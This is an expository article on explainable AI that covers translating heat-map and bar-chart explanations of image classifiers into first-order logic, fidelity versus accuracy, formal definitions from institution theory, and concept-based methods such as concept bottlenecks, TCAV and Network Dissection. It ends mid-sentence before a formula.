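# Lifting semantic explanations into symbolic languages such as first-order logic

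## Explaining a classifier by pictures and by sentences

Lifting a semantic explanation into a symbolic language means turning a picture or chart that explains a computer's decision into a sentence of a formal language, such as first-order logic. This is part of explainable artificial intelligence, the branch of AI research that tries to show people why a trained system gave a particular answer. The system is usually a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as photographs of birds into species. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which compute their answers from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell the reason for an answer directly from those numbers.

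Researchers have mostly explained classifiers with pictures. A heat map colours the parts of a photograph that contributed to the classifier's answer, and a bar chart shows how much each feature contributed. *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* (Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2023) calls such explanations semantic, because they attach concrete values to symbols such as pixels. It contrasts them with syntactic explanations, which consist of sentences, and recommends "lifting" the pictures into sentences.

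### One bird, three explanations

The Rose-breasted Grosbeak is a songbird with a red patch on its white breast and a black-and-white tail. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) trained a classifier on a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species. For one photograph of this bird, the classifier gave the correct species a probability of 83%. Three explanations could accompany that answer.

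A heat map would lay a transparent colour over the photograph, with red where the evidence for "grosbeak" was strong. *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) used mock-ups of such maps for users of Merlin, a bird identification app, with captions describing the red regions as evidence for the named species. If the map highlights the grosbeak's breast, the viewer knows where the evidence lies, but the map does not separate the breast patch's colour, outline and contrast with the white feathers, which are all in the same place.

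Park's own explanation is a bar chart. The classifier estimates the probability of 112 named features, then scores each species by a weighted sum of those probabilities. The length of a bar is the feature's weight for the species multiplied by the difference between the feature's probability in this photograph and its average over the training photographs. The longest bars for the grosbeak are labeled "NOT solid belly pattern", "NOT solid breast pattern" and "multi-colored breast pattern", and the shorter ones include those for a white upper tail and "NOT black bill color".

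A made-up IF-THEN rule for the same prediction, based on the top of that chart, might be "IF the breast is multicoloured AND the belly is NOT solid in pattern, THEN the bird is a Rose-breasted Grosbeak."

The rule looks like the chart without its bars, but it combines features differently. The bars add up, so a strong feature can make up for a weak one, whereas a single failed condition makes the rule fail. "NOT" also has a different meaning in the rule. Park prints it when a feature is less likely than average, and the black bill still had a probability of 0.20. In a rule the bill is either black or it isn't, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. The rule also drops 110 of the 112 features, and other species may well satisfy the two that remain.

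### How Grad-CAM and LIME work

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, described a widely used way of making heat maps. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid in which every cell records how strongly the filter responded to that part of the photograph. Grad-CAM usually takes the last convolutional layer and calculates, for every cell of every feature map, how fast the score for "grosbeak" would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. This rate is the gradient. Averaging the gradients over a feature map gives that map a single weight. Grad-CAM then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero so that only evidence in favour of the class remains:

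$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here *y* is the score for the class, *A*ᵏ is the *k*-th feature map, *Z* is the number of cells in it, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues studied, the grid is 14 by 14, so 196 values cover the whole photograph.

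Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that the averaging treats a filter as equally relevant everywhere in the image, which dilutes the signal from a small target. They kept a separate weight for each position and combined several layers. On brain scans with small tumours, the hottest point of the map then fell on the tumour 71% more often than with the best earlier method they tested. Sharper maps help show which part of the image mattered, but Selvaraju and colleagues conceded that a Grad-CAM map may pick out a cat perfectly well and still leave it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat".

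LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs nothing from the classifier except its answers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, begin by cutting the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They make many copies of the photograph, grey out a random selection of patches in each, and run the classifier on every copy. They then fit a linear formula *g* that estimates the classifier's score from the list of patches still visible, choosing its weights so as to make this sum small:

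$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

In the sum, *f*(*z*) is the classifier's score for the altered copy *z*, and *z′* is a row of ones and zeros recording which patches remain. The factor π(*z*) shrinks as the copy differs more from the original, so the closest copies count most. The fitted weights are the explanation, and a cap on the number of patches with a non-zero weight (ten in one of the paper's image examples) keeps it short. For a table of patient data, the weights make a bar chart with named bars, but for a photograph they pick out patches that have no names.

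*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 21,000 papers had cited this work by January 2025, and also surveys its faults. Repeated runs on the same input can produce different weights, and a linear formula can misrepresent a classifier with more complicated behavior. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on product-review classifiers simple enough that the important words were known in advance, and it recovered over 90% of those words. But they also noted a limit that more sampling cannot remove, because an explanation can only use the symbols it has. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", switching patches on and off cannot reveal that the tone is the reason, because no patch represents it.

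In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students with training in machine learning. Before seeing any explanation, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. After seeing the LIME patches, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. The patches helped the students notice the flaw, but the students did the lifting themselves by supplying the word "snow". *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) expresses a similar flaw as a formula that already contains the word, snow ∧ tree ↔ wolf.

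### The logic in the sentences

Propositional logic builds formulas out of whole statements, each either true or false of the photograph at hand: *multicoloured_breast*, *solid_belly*, *grosbeak*. The sign ¬ means NOT, ∧ means AND, and ∨ means OR in the sense of "at least one of the two". A literal is a single statement or its negation, such as ¬solid_belly. The arrow → stands for implication, "if … then", and the double arrow ↔ for "if and only if". The grosbeak rule becomes:

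multicoloured_breast ∧ ¬solid_belly → grosbeak

An implication is false only when its if-part is true and its then-part is false. The formula above therefore holds for a bird with a plain breast whether or not the bird is a grosbeak. Using the rule as a classifier requires adding that birds failing the condition are not grosbeaks, which amounts to replacing → with ↔.

Rules for a whole class often come in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of several ANDs of literals. In an example from Ciravegna and colleagues, a photograph of a face might yield nose ∧ lips → human, and a photograph of somebody from behind might yield feet ∧ hair ∧ ears → human. Joining these with OR gives (nose ∧ lips) ∨ (feet ∧ hair ∧ ears) → human, where satisfying either bracket is enough to count as human.

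First-order logic opens the statements up. It speaks of objects, and of predicates that hold or fail of them. The same rule in first-order form is:

∀x (multicoloured_breast(x) ∧ ¬solid_belly(x) → grosbeak(x))

The variable x ranges over birds and the quantifier ∀ means "for every". Ciravegna and colleagues, like many others in the field, drop the quantifier and the "(x)" to save space, and the formula then looks propositional again. Little is lost, because every predicate here describes one and the same bird. The extra power of first-order logic appears when a sentence needs several objects and a relation between them:

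∀x (∃y (patch(y) ∧ red(y) ∧ on_breast(y, x)) → grosbeak(x))

The quantifier ∃ means "there is at least one", so the if-part requires at least one red patch on the bird's breast. Propositional logic can represent this only with a single predefined symbol, *red_breast_patch*, which does not represent the patch, its colour and its position separately.

### Fidelity and accuracy

A rule's accuracy is the share of inputs on which it gives the true label, and its fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the classifier. A rule can therefore be right about birds but wrong about the classifier, or the reverse. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, define fidelity as how well a simple predictor imitates the classifier. They compute it with the same scores as accuracy, but use the classifier's answers in place of the true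 labels.

The ten photographs below are invented. The rule outputs "grosbeak" when the breast is multicoloured and the belly is not solid, and "other" otherwise.

| Photo | Multicoloured breast | Solid belly | Rule | Classifier | True species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | grosbeak | grosbeak | grosbeak |
| 2 | yes | no | grosbeak | grosbeak | grosbeak |
| 3 | yes | no | grosbeak | grosbeak | grosbeak |
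| 4 | yes | no | grosbeak | grosbeak | other |
| 5 | yes | no | grosbeak | grosbeak | other |
| 6 | yes | yes | other | other | other |
| 7 | no | yes | other | other | other |
| 8 | no | yes | other | other | other |
| 9 | no | yes | other | other | grosbeak |
| 10 | no | no | other | grosbeak | other |

The rule matches the classifier on photographs 1 to 9, so its fidelity is 90%. It matches the true species on seven photographs (all but 4, 5 and 9), so its accuracy is 70%. The classifier is right on six. On photograph 10 the rule is right and the classifier is wrong, so the rule fails as an explanation there because it hides a mistake that a user would want to know about. A perfect rule for recognising grosbeaks would score 100% on accuracy but 60% on fidelity.

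Accuracy and fidelity also differ in real tests. Ciravegna and colleagues measured both for rules extracted from networks designed for that purpose. With their best-performing design, the rules for bird species had an accuracy of 93.7% and a fidelity of 95.2%. With the same design, the rules for predicting whether intensive-care patients would survive had an accuracy of 71.8% and a fidelity of 88.4%, so a report that gave only one of these two figures would leave a very different impression depending on which it gave.

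A rule can have high fidelity without capturing the classifier's reasons, because fidelity compares only answers. On the 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, a rule about ear shape could match every answer of a classifier that relied entirely on snow. Some writers therefore set a stricter standard. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), for example, uses "fidelity" to mean agreement with the classifier's internal workings, which is much harder to measure. Below, "fidelity" means only that the answers match.

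### Scope and origin of an explanation

Fidelity also depends on which inputs are counted. A local explanation covers a single prediction or the neighbourhood of one input, and a global explanation covers a whole class or all inputs. LIME is designed to be local, so its linear formula needs to fit only the altered copies of one photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter a great deal near one input and hardly at all overall, or the other way round. A rule drawn from one grosbeak photograph may describe the classifier's behaviour near that photograph exactly and still fail on another grosbeak photograph. Without its quantifier, the local rule reads the same as a global one, so a reader cannot tell how far it applies.

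Explanations also differ in origin. Post-hoc methods, such as Grad-CAM and LIME, explain a classifier after it has been trained. A built-in explanation comes from the classifier's own computation. Park's bar chart is built in, because the classifier computes its species scores from those same features and weights, and the bars break the expected score down exactly. A decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, is also built in, and a rule read off from its tests automatically has 100% fidelity. Post-hoc methods work on classifiers already in use, but their explanations may not reflect how the classifier reached its answer. *Soft-CAM* (2025) raises this problem about heat maps in medicine. Built-in explanations are also limited, at least for images. Park's bars explain the step from named features to species, but not the step from pixels to "multi-colored breast pattern",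 which a neural network performs.

Barbiero and colleagues hold that the pictures stimulate the imagination but limit the scope and robustness of an explanation, and that symbolic languages convey meaning better. Whether they are right depends on what people gain and lose when a sentence replaces the picture. With the grosbeak rule, a birdwatcher gains names for the evidence, an explicit account of how the pieces combine, and a claim that anyone can check against many new photographs. The birdwatcher loses the position and shape of the patch, the strength of each piece of evidence, and whatever the classifier responded to that has no name in the vocabulary. The rule may also be false of the classifier and still read just as clearly.

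## The proposal to lift semantic explanations and its formal definitions

Barbiero and colleagues set out to define "explanation", a word that researchers in explainable AI were using without an agreed mathematical meaning. They took their definition from logic, which distinguishes the sentences of a language (syntax) from what makes those sentences true or false (semantics). Their recommendation to lift pictures into sentences rests on this distinction. They make the recommendation in a single paragraph, where they give reasons and list earlier attempts but don't describe a procedure.

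### Signatures, sentences and structures

The definition uses institution theory, which Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall set out in a 1992 article. Other computer scientists had invented many logics for specifying what a program should do. Goguen and Burstall described what these logics have in common, so that a result proved once would hold for all of them.

An institution starts from signatures, which are collections of symbols such as *multicoloured_breast*, *solid_belly* and *grosbeak*. The grammar of the logic determines which sentences people can build from these symbols, such as the grosbeak rule. A structure gives the symbols meaning. In propositional logic, a structure assigns true or false to each symbol, so one labelled photograph supplies one structure. In first-order logic, a structure consists of a set of objects and specifies which objects each predicate holds of. The institution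 also defines when a structure *M* makes a sentence *e* true, written *M* ⊨ *e*.

Goguen and Burstall required that a change of symbols should never change what is true. Suppose a renaming ρ replaces the three bird symbols with *m*, *s* and *g*, so that the grosbeak rule becomes m ∧ ¬s → g. Then for every structure *M*′ that interprets the new symbols:

$$M'\models\rho(e)\quad\text{if and only if}\quad\rho(M')\models e$$

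Here ρ(*e*) is the renamed sentence, and ρ(*M*′) is the structure *M*′ expressed in the old symbols, so *multicoloured_breast* is true in ρ(*M*′) exactly when *m* is true in *M*′.

A renaming that meets this condition preserves truth but can lose detail. It may give two old symbols the same new name, for example by turning both *scarlet_patch* and *crimson_patch* into *red_patch*, so that nobody can express the difference between scarlet and crimson in the new language. Barbiero and colleagues suggest using renamings to study how systems communicate and understand explanations, since a renaming translates one party's symbols into another's. A listener with fewer words for red would then receive a true explanation that doesn't specify the shade.

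### The definition of an explanation

In the framework of Barbiero and colleagues, a classifier takes an input and learned parameters and returns an output. An explainer returns both an output and an explanation. Given an institution and a signature, a syntactic explanation is a set of sentences over that signature. A semantic explanation is "a model of a set of sentences", meaning a structure that makes the sentences true. The definition doesn't require either kind of explanation to agree with the classifier, so even a bad explanation such as "everything that flies is a bird" would count as a syntactic explanation.

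Their first example uses propositional logic, with symbols for flying, being an animal and being a plane. The syntactic explanation is:

flies ∧ ¬animal → plane

For the semantic explanation they give the formula's truth function, a table showing whether the formula is true for each combination of truth values of its symbols. This does not fit well with their own definition, which counts any structure that makes the formula true as a semantic explanation. The three symbols allow eight combinations, and the formula is false only for a flying thing that is neither an animal nor a plane, such as a kite. Each of the other seven combinations would therefore be a semantic explanation by itself, whereas the truth function covers all eight. Taken literally, the definition also accepts the structure in which all three symbols are false, which describes a chair.

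The slip affects what lifting would involve, because the whole truth function determines the formula up to logical equivalence, while a single structure can fit many formulas that aren't equivalent. For example, an object that flies, isn't an animal and is a plane fits the formula above, but it also fits "everything that flies is a plane". A heat map of one photograph is like the single structure in this respect.

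Grad-CAM is their second example. The signature has one predicate, *S* for "salient", and a constant *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on for each pixel. If SalPix is the set of the most salient pixels, the syntactic explanation joins one statement for each of them with AND:

$$\bigwedge_{p\in \mathrm{SalPix}} S(p)$$

The heat map is the semantic explanation, because it assigns concrete values to the symbols in that sentence. LIME is formalized the same way, with a constant for each feature and a predicate *R* for "relevant". Its syntactic explanation is the conjunction of *R*(*f*) over the important features, and its semantic explanation is the bar chart. Barbiero and colleagues classify most existing methods as semantic. Their examples of syntactic approaches are natural deduction and the sequent calculus, two systems for writing proofs.

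Both conjunctions leave out information. A heat map has degrees, so someone must pick a threshold to turn it into a structure. LIME's weights can be negative, when a feature counts against the class, and *R*(*f*) does not record the sign. More importantly, neither conjunction mentions the class. The formula about planes has an if-part and a then-part, so people can apply it to a new object and compare the result with the classifier's answer. The conjunction of salient pixels only lists what one method marked in one photograph. Its fidelity can't be measured because it predicts nothing about other photographs.

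### Equal expressive power

Barbiero and colleagues use the two conjunctions to argue that heat maps and bar charts have the same expressive power. Each signature contains a one-place predicate and a list of constants. If there are as many pixels as features, a renaming can turn *S* into *R* and each *p*ᵢ into *f*ᵢ. Every sentence about the map then becomes a sentence about the chart, and the condition on renaming guarantees that its truth value stays the same. Anyone can therefore convert a heat map into an equivalent bar chart, or the reverse. On this view, an experiment in which people compare the two formats measures the expressive power of the visualisation, not that of the explanation.

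The mathematics is correct, but the renaming does not account for what the names refer to. The constant *f*₇ might stand for a patient's blood pressure and *p*₇ for a pixel in the corner of a scan. The two are formally interchangeable, but a doctor can use only the blood pressure.

If expressive power depends only on the signature and the grammar, then writing a heat map as a conjunction of *S*(*p*) statements adds none, because the signature hasn't changed. A useful lift has to introduce new symbols, such as *multicoloured_breast*. But a renaming must send constants to constants, and predicates to predicates that take the same number of objects, so it can't turn several thousand pixel constants into one predicate of birds. The guarantee that translation preserves truth therefore doesn't cover useful lifts like this one.

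### Other meanings of the two words

Other papers use "semantic" and "syntactic" differently, sometimes in nearly the opposite sense. In *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020) start from the argument that all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, and so Socrates is mortal. One explanation of the conclusion shows how the two premises combine to produce it. They associate this with syntax and call it an explanation of the mechanism. The semantic explanation concerns what it means to be a man and to be mortal. Someone who knows those meanings would distrust the conclusion "Socrates is a duck" without inspecting the proof. Atakishiyev and colleagues compare current explanations of image classifiers to the mechanism kind, and they regard heat maps as debugging tools that ignore what an image means.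 A Grad-CAM map is therefore semantic for Barbiero and colleagues but close to syntactic for Atakishiyev and colleagues.

*Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) applies both "syntactic" and "semantic" to symbolic explanations in description logic, a family of languages for recording facts and general rules about a subject. A syntactic explanation may use only recorded facts, while a semantic one may also use facts that follow from them. In one example, the rules are that professors are qualified and that qualified nominees receive a job offer. The recorded facts are that Alice is a professor and a nominee, and that Bob is qualified. The syntactic explanation for why only Alice got an offer would be that she is a professor and a nominee and Bob is neither. The better, semantic explanation is that both are qualified but only Alice was nominated.

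In *Semantic Explanations and Reasoning for Machine Learning Models*, Papi calls explanations "semantic" when they are built on ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field. Barbiero and colleagues would call sentences in an ontology's formal language "syntactic". Below, "semantic" and "syntactic" have the meanings Barbiero and colleagues gave them.

### The argument for lifting

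Barbiero and colleagues argue that a semantic explanation is tied to a particular context, such as one image, which often narrows its scope, makes it less robust and so hinders understanding in the long run. They cite two works from 2019. In *Interpretation of neural networks is fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that changes to an image too small for people to notice can drastically alter a heat map while the predicted label stays the same. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Cynthia Rudin pointed out that the heat maps for two unrelated classes, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", can look almost alike on the same photograph.

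Both findings count against heat maps, but neither supports translating them. If a tiny change to the image moves the red region from the bird's breast to a branch, a sentence derived from the map will change too. Rudin advised using classifiers that people can read directly instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact, at least where the stakes are high, and this applies equally when the explanation is a sentence. The claim about understanding "in the long run" has the least support, since neither work followed readers over time.

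The argument for sentences is that a symbolic language, whether first-order logic or a natural language such as English, conveys meaning better. The proposal cites Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) and Gary Marcus's *The next decade in AI* (2020) in support. Kahneman's book is about human judgement and distinguishes quick intuition from slow, deliberate reasoning. The intended link is presumably that deliberate reasoning works with explicit statements. Marcus argued that AI systems need to manipulate symbols to become robust, which concerns how to build them rather than what their users understand. Finding out whether readers do better with a formula than with a picture requires experiments on readers, and neither work provides any for classifiers.

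Natural language also fits the definition poorly, because a syntactic explanation needs a signature and an exact rule for when a structure makes a sentence true. The logician Richard Montague supplied such rules for fragments of English, but nobody has them for the whole language.

From these two premises, Barbiero and colleagues conclude that "accurately lifting" semantic explanations into a symbolic language is a promising and neglected research direction. They don't define "accurately".

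The proposal dates from a September 2023 version of the paper. Barbiero and colleagues presented the paper at the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Valletta in July 2024, and Springer published it in the proceedings with Francesco Giannini as first author. The published version very probably contains the lifting passage too. Its abstract still mentions an analysis of "commonly overlooked aspects of explaining methods", the part of the paper that contained the passage in 2023. The file that Sapienza University of Rome lists as the accepted manuscript is also exactly the same size as the 2023 version.

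### Length and vocabulary

Turning a picture into a sentence is easy, but the sentence can be very long. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 50,176 pixels. If 10% of them are salient, the conjunction has about 5,000 parts, and a person who read one part per second would need more than 80 minutes to read it.

Even so, the conjunction doesn't describe the thresholded map exactly. It would also be true of a map with every pixel in red, because it leaves out the remaining 45,000 or so pixels. Adding ¬*S*(*p*) for each of those pixels makes the description exact. The same method works for any finite map, even without a threshold, since a computer stores only finitely many levels of red and the signature could have a predicate for each level.

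The length depends on the symbols available. Suppose the salient pixels form a square of 71 by 71, which makes 5,041. With symbols for rows, columns and the order of numbers, one line describes the map exactly:

∀p (S(p) ↔ 61 ≤ row(p) ≤ 131 ∧ 81 ≤ column(p) ≤ 151)

An irregular region needs a longer sentence, and no vocabulary can describe every map briefly. Identifying an arbitrary set of 5,000 pixels out of 50,000 takes about 23,500 yes-or-no answers, because there are so many possible sets. Real heat maps are much more orderly. The Grad-CAM maps described earlier are built from only 196 values, so selecting 10% of them means choosing about 20 cells.

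The sentence about rows and columns is short and exact but useless to a birdwatcher, because nobody could learn from it that the square covers a bird's breast. The word "breast" has to come from somewhere other than the map, as does the decision that the breast's colour mattered and its outline did not.

Size is a known complaint about logical explanations more generally. *Categorical Explaining Functors* (Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues, 2025), a later theory of when rules stay consistent with a network, lists it among the limits of methods that give formal guarantees for their explanations.

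### Many sentences for one picture

Shortening a sentence means leaving things out, and there are many ways to do that. Take a photograph of a bird with a multicoloured breast and no solid belly, which the classifier calls a grosbeak. That is one structure for three symbols. The grosbeak rule is true in it, and so are all of these:

- multicoloured_breast → grosbeak
- ¬solid_belly → grosbeak
- grosbeak → multicoloured_breast
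- solid_belly → grosbeak

The last formula is true even though this bird's belly isn't solid, because an implication with a false if-part is always true. Three symbols allow 256 formulas with different truth functions, and half of them, 128, are true of any given photograph.

The choice among them affects fidelity. Among the ten invented photographs in the earlier table, the grosbeak rule disagreed with the classifier on number 10, a bird with neither a multicoloured breast nor a solid belly. The shorter rule "grosbeak if and only if the belly is not solid" matches the classifier on all ten. Both rules are true of photograph 1, so no picture of that photograph could show which rule is better. Choosing between them requires running the classifier on more photographs.

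Anyone who lifts a picture therefore needs a standard for preferring one sentence to another, and reasonable standards conflict. Koopmann and colleagues studied this problem for questions of the form "why Alice and not Bob?". In their main example, an employer interviews qualified people who have published in a journal, and a person is qualified if they lead a group or have funding. Alice leads a group, has funding and has published in a journal. Bob is a postdoc who has published somewhere that isn't listed as a journal, and the rules bar postdocs from leading groups. One explanation is that Alice has a journal article and funding, and Bob has neither. Another replaces funding with leading a group. The basic definition also allows a third, which only restates that Alice was interviewed and Bob was not.

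Koopmann and colleagues compared three standards for an explanation: keeping the list of differences as small as possible, avoiding contradictions with known facts about Bob, and including as much as possible of what the two candidates share. The explanations about funding and about leading a group both keep the differences minimal. The funding explanation also avoids contradictions, while the group explanation contradicts the fact that Bob is a postdoc but includes more of what the candidates share. Neither is better on logical grounds, and a person asking the question may care about only one of them.

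### Three things called lifting

Barbiero and colleagues cite six works published between 1984 and 2023 as attempts at lifting. None of them starts from a heat map or a bar chart. The word "lifting" covers three tasks: translating an existing explanation, imitating a classifier, and learning rules directly from data.

Learning from data is the oldest of the three tasks. Breiman and colleagues described how to grow decision trees from labelled examples in *Classification and Regression Trees* (1984), some three decades before Grad-CAM and LIME. Letham and colleagues (2015) learned ordered lists of IF-THEN rules for predicting strokes. In both cases the rules are the classifier, and there is no earlier explanation to lift. Costa and colleagues (2018) trained a network on written reviews to produce explanations in English. This is closest to learning from data, although the result is free text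 rather than rules.

Two works from 2018 imitate a classifier. In a paper separate from their survey, Guidotti and colleagues trained a simple predictor to copy a classifier's outputs near one input, then extracted a rule from that predictor. Ribeiro and colleagues, two years after LIME, introduced Anchors, which searches for an IF-THEN rule that secures a particular prediction. Both methods start from the classifier's outputs and don't use pictures. The sixth work, on Logic Explained Networks, belongs to two groups because, as Fioravanti and colleagues note, such a network can either be the classifier or imitate another one.

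The paper's classification of methods reflects this split. It lists decision trees and Logic Explained Networks among the explainers that learn predictions and explanations together, and Anchors among the methods that explain a classifier after training. This mixture is common in the field. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed symbolic explanation for deep learning from January 2017 to June 2025 and found that the literature includes extracting rules from networks, feeding rules into them, and hybrid designs, without a unifying view.

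The three tasks need different tests. Rules learned from data need to be accurate about the world, and their fidelity is 100% by construction. A rule that imitates a classifier needs to be faithful to that classifier. The translation of a heat map must match the map, and the map must match the classifier. Errors can enter at either step, so a sentence that translates the map perfectly may still misrepresent the classifier.

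*Bridging Explanations and Logics*, by Schuler, Scotti and colleagues, proposes a literal translation of explanations into logic. A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, would take a Grad-CAM map and turn it into statements in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which each fact can have a probability. The paper illustrates the idea with a classifier for cats and dogs and reports no experiments.

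In the illustration, the map is red around the animal's ears. The language model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the map highlighting pointy ears, 0.1 to whiskers and 0.05 to round ears. A separate knowledge base contains the fact that cats have pointy ears, with probability 0.9. Under a rule that combines the two, a feature explains an animal if the map highlights the feature and that kind of animal has it. Multiplying 0.95 by 0.9 gives 0.855, the probability that pointy ears explain "cat".

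The classifier supplied only the location of the red region, so the result may not give its actual reason. The word "pointy" came from the language model, and the classifier may have responded to the fur on the ears or to the background behind them. Schuler and colleagues acknowledge that language models can invent content, and call for ways to check it. The final figure also mixes evidence about the classifier with the 0.9, which is a fact about cats. The knowledge base gives dogs pointy ears with probability 0.1. If the classifier had wrongly labelled the image "dog" and produced the same map, the explanation would therefore receive only 0.095, even if pointy ears had caused the mistake.

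## Turning image content into named predicates

A rule about grosbeaks needs predicates such as *multicoloured_breast*(x), but a photograph supplies only pixels, so someone has to build a detector that takes a photograph and returns yes, no or a score for the named property. Researchers have built detectors from labelled photographs, from the internal values of neural networks trained for other purposes, and from systems that match images with text. A badly built detector can make a rule unreliable without any visible sign, because the predicate keeps the same name whatever the detector responds to.

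### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues set out the most direct method in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). People label every training photograph with named properties, called concepts, as well as with its species. One network learns to predict the concepts from the pixels, and another learns to predict the species from the concept scores alone:

$$x\;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\;(\hat c_1,\dots,\hat c_k)\;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\;\hat y$$

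Here *x* is the photograph, each *ĉ* is a score between 0 and 1 for one concept, and *ŷ* is the predicted species. Park's classifier, which produced the grosbeak bar chart, works this way. A cut-off, usually 0.5, turns each score into a predicate, and Logic Explained Networks build formulas from such predicates. A user can also correct a wrong score by hand and see how the predicted species changes.

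The method needs many labels, and its predicates can only mean what the labels mean. Most research on concept bottlenecks uses Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with yes-or-no labels for 312 attributes. Each label came from a single online worker who was not a bird expert. One worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous, a reddish brown.

To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph received the label "black wings". Koh and colleagues then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote. The version used for Logic Explained Networks has 108 attributes.

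The vote changes what a predicate means. Before the vote, *black_wing*(x) recorded what a worker saw in photograph x, but afterward it is true if workers marked black wings in more than half of the photographs of x's species. Female Rose-breasted Grosbeaks, which are streaky brown and have no red patch, therefore get the males' labels if most of the photographs show males. A bird can also be labeled as having black legs when its legs are out of the frame. Each photograph had its own logical structure before the vote, but afterward there are at most 200 different structures, one for each species. A rule that infers the species from these predicates is therefore partly circular, because the species determined their values.

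Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted labels with the original ones. The two sets agree on about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs, and on only 84% of the pairs for which the worker was certain. A detector that reported only what each photograph shows would therefore score about 82% against the voted labels. Their concept bottleneck scored 94.8%, which it could reach only by recognising the species and filling in its usual attributes. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) keeps the voted labels because they improve performance, but warns that they can make a classifier less fair.

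### Directions and clusters in a trained network

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, needs no retraining and only a few dozen example images per concept. Been Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2018. To test whether stripes matter to a classifier of animals, a user collects some images of stripes and some random images. At a chosen layer, the network turns each image into a list of numbers, its activations. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations, and the direction at right angles to its boundary, *v*, stands for "more striped". The TCAV score for the class "zebra" is the share of zebra photographs whose zebra score would rise if their activations moved slightly in that direction:

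$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X:\nabla h(a(x))\cdot v>0\}\big|}{|X|}$$

*X* is the set of zebra photographs, *a*(*x*) is the list of activations for photograph *x*, and *h* is the part of the network that computes the zebra score from those activations.

A TCAV score of 0.9 describes the class as a whole, not whether any one photograph shows stripes. The linear classifier can be used for that by making *striped*(x) true when the activations of x fall on the striped side of its boundary. But the classifier depends on the examples used to train it. If all the striped examples show animals and the random ones don't, the predicate may mean "animal" instead. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, note that concept-based explanations can change with the examples or the layer even when the network stays the same.

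ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations), which Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019, finds concepts without being given examples of them. It cuts the photographs of one class into segments of several sizes, runs each segment through the network, groups the segments with similar activations, and ranks the groups by TCAV score. For basketball photographs, players' jerseys ranked above the ball. The groups have no names, so a person has to look at the segments and choose a word, as the students did with "snow" in the wolf experiment. Someone else might call the jerseys "bright clothing", which would be a different predicate.

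### Labels for single units

Other methods name the individual units of a network, such as the filters that produce feature maps. In Network Dissection, David Bau and colleagues (2017) used images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. They enlarged each unit's feature map to the size of the image and kept only the strongest 0.5% of its activations. They then compared this region *A* with the outlined region *B* for each concept:

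$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

This measure, intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Each unit receives the label with the highest value, and Bau and colleagues counted the unit as a detector for that label if the value exceeded 0.04. A unit could therefore qualify as a "dog" detector even if almost 96% of the combined area lay outside the overlap.

A single label often describes a unit poorly. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas searched for logical combinations of labels. Their search starts from the best single labels, extends them with AND, OR and NOT, and keeps only the best few formulas at each step. For one unit, the search found the formula (water ∨ river) ∧ ¬blue. In a scene classifier, formulas of up to ten labels raised the average overlap with the units' activations from about 0.06 to about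 0.10. This comes close to literal lifting, because the input is a thresholded activation map and the output is a formula. But each formula describes one unit, not the classifier's decision, and an overlap of 0.10 means that the formula and the unit's activations coincide on only about 10% of the area that either covers.

A search through many labels can also find one that fits the test images by luck. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived a limit on this error. They observed that naming a unit reverses machine learning, which searches for a network to match given labels, so the statistical theory of learning applies to it. Suppose the set *C* of candidate labels is finite and the *n* test images are an independent random sample. If sim is the share of all images on which a label and the unit agree,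 then with probability at least 1 − δ:

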